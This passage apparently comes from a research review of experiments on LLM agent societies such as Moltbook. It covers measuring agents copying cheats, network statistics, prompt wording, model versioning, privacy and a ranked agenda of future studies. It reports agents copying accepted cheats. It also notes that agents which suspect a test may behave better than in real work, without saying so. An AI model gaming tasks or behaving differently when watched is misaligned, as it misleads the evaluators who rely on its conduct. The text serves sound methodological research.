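*Behaviour.* An agent's choices, when they require giving something up, matter more than what it says about itself. The choice should preferably be on a task unrelated to the conversation. Researchers also have to decide what counts as the behaviour. Vaid's software flagged possible cheats, and language models that didn't know the experimental condition then read them. The models confirmed only 78 per cent of the flags in the first experiment, but 99 per cent or more in the next six, which used a revised version of the software. People should check a sample too, since a model acting as judge may miss the same things as the models it is judging.

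*Structure.* Network measures can change for purely arithmetical reasons. Lai and colleagues, for example, divide an agent's number of different partners by its number of conversations. If an agent picks at random among nine possible partners, this ratio averages 0.80 after five conversations and 0.62 after ten, so an agent that only talks more would seem more restricted in its choice of partners. A fair comparison is a random network in which every agent has the same number of conversations as in the real one.

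Ferrarotti and colleagues recommend measures from information theory that can cover all three. Mutual information measures how much one agent's choice reveals about another's. If two agents choose k and z equally often and always match, it is 1 bit, and if they choose independently, it is 0. But it is also 1 bit if the matching agents have never met and are following the same instruction. Transfer entropy measures how much A's past helps to predict B's next choice, beyond what B's own past reveals. But if an owner gives agent A an instruction on Monday and agent B the same one on Tuesday, A will wrongly appear to influence B. These measures are therefore most useful for describing the results of a randomised experiment, and can't replace one.

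### Prompts, withdrawn models and suspicious agents

A study that words its instructions in only one way cannot show whether its results depend on that wording. When Vaid added a note to the record that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent with GPT-4.1 but only from 95 to 81 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna. Researchers should write several versions of each prompt, assign them at random and report how much the results vary between them.

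Researchers should report and vary the rules of interaction as carefully as they do the model and the prompt, as *Artificial Institutions* (2026) recommends. The paper reports that rules about communication and the order of moves can change a group's results even when the agents' identities, preferences and payoff instructions stay the same. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* also calls for simulations that vary prompts, models, memory and rules.

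Companies withdraw and revise their models, which can spoil an experiment partway through or make it impossible to repeat. Zheng and colleagues used one DeepSeek model name for the agents that talked and another for the agents that didn't, and they didn't record the exact versions. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from a difference between models. Vaid recorded a fixed version of each OpenAI model, but that helps only while OpenAI still offers those versions.

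Every major study should include at least one open model, whose files anyone can keep. Researchers should also save the full context for each answer. Others could then replay the same messages to later models and test whether those models are easier or harder to influence, even though nobody could rerun the original society.

Agents may also recognise a famous experiment from their training data, as Barrie and Törnberg argued in the case of the naming game. Researchers could change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. An agent repeating what it has read will tend to keep giving that answer, while one learning from the game should stop.

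Agents that suspect they are being tested are harder to deal with, since they may behave better than they would in real work. Researchers could give agents the same choice in an obvious test and in a realistic job, and compare what they do. Counting how often agents mention a test is useful but not enough, because an agent can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

### Platform records and the people involved

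The public archive of Moltbook that Li and colleagues used contains posts, comments, votes and profiles. To study influence, researchers would also need to know what was in each agent's context when it wrote, which model version it ran on, and whether its owner had just given it an instruction. The context matters most, because without it a researcher can't tell whether an agent saw the post it is supposed to have copied.

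No single company is likely to hold all of this information. Meta, which owns Moltbook, could record which posts the site sent to each agent, but the instructions an agent received from its owner may exist only on that person's computer. Volunteers could install software that logs these instructions. For accounts that nobody logs, *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) addresses how to estimate effects without knowing which accounts are human. Companies may also be reluctant to test their agents together. Hammond and colleagues note that such tests could expose commercial secrets, and suggest that governments help to arrange them.

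Research on agents can involve people who never agreed to take part. An agent's messages may contain private details about its owner, and even its instructions can reveal a lot. Hammond and colleagues point out that privacy losses add up when several systems handle one person's data, and they also add up when a platform releases its records repeatedly. It would be safer for researchers to run their analyses on the platform's own computers and take away only the totals.

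Experiments on a live site need more care than observation does. Researchers can reasonably plant an invented word there, but not a cheat or a false medical claim, because agents with access to real accounts could act on it and people could believe it. Researchers should get the owners' consent before changing what their agents read. In experiments with volunteers, researchers should hide whether a partner is human, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did, only when the research question requires it, and should tell the volunteers the truth afterwards.

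### Which studies to run first

| Rank | Study | Result that should change minds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live, replayed and isolated societies, with several models | If live partners add little to replayed text or solo writing, much of what looks social is an effect of long contexts |
| 2 | A friendly history before an accepted cheat | If real histories prevent copying and transcripts don't, Lai and colleagues' case for self-regulation becomes much stronger |
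| 3 | Random changes to what agents read on a live platform | If agents still write differently weeks later, in other forums, influence on Moltbook lasts longer than it seems to |
| 4 | Training models on text that contains agents' invented falsehoods | If a small share of such text is enough, the loop that Lai and colleagues feared is a practical danger |
| 5 | Volunteers who use different chatbots for months | If their friends' words or opinions also change, chatbots can influence people who don't use them |

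The first study has priority because its result affects how to interpret almost all the others. If live conversation has a large effect of its own in several models, that would be evidence against the view that a shared model explains most of what groups do. If it has almost no effect, Zheng and colleagues would have to stop using the word "social", and Lai and colleagues' agents might have changed just as much by talking to themselves.

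The second experiment is the easiest way to settle a real disagreement. Before seeing an accepted cheat, each coding agent would get a real party history, another group's transcript, a neutral conversation or nothing. The histories should come from about 50 separate parties, because 84 agents that share one party's history would be weak evidence about parties in general. If neither real histories nor transcripts worked, there would be much less support for the hope that agents will restrain one another through goodwill, and explicit warnings would look like the better tool.

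On a live platform, the third study could test the rival explanations of how agents behave on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues found that agents respond to rewards and hostility, while Li and colleagues found mainly sorting. The site could show some agents more posts from a randomly chosen forum for a month. If those agents wrote like that forum only while they were seeing the extra posts, both explanations would be partly right. If the change persisted after the extra posts stopped, the claim that forums attract agents but don't change them would be wrong.

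The last two studies would matter most to the public, but they would be slow and expensive. The fourth requires training a new model for each proportion of agent-written text tested, along with controls, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. The fifth would need to follow the volunteers as well as friends who have agreed to take part, and those friends probably use chatbots too.
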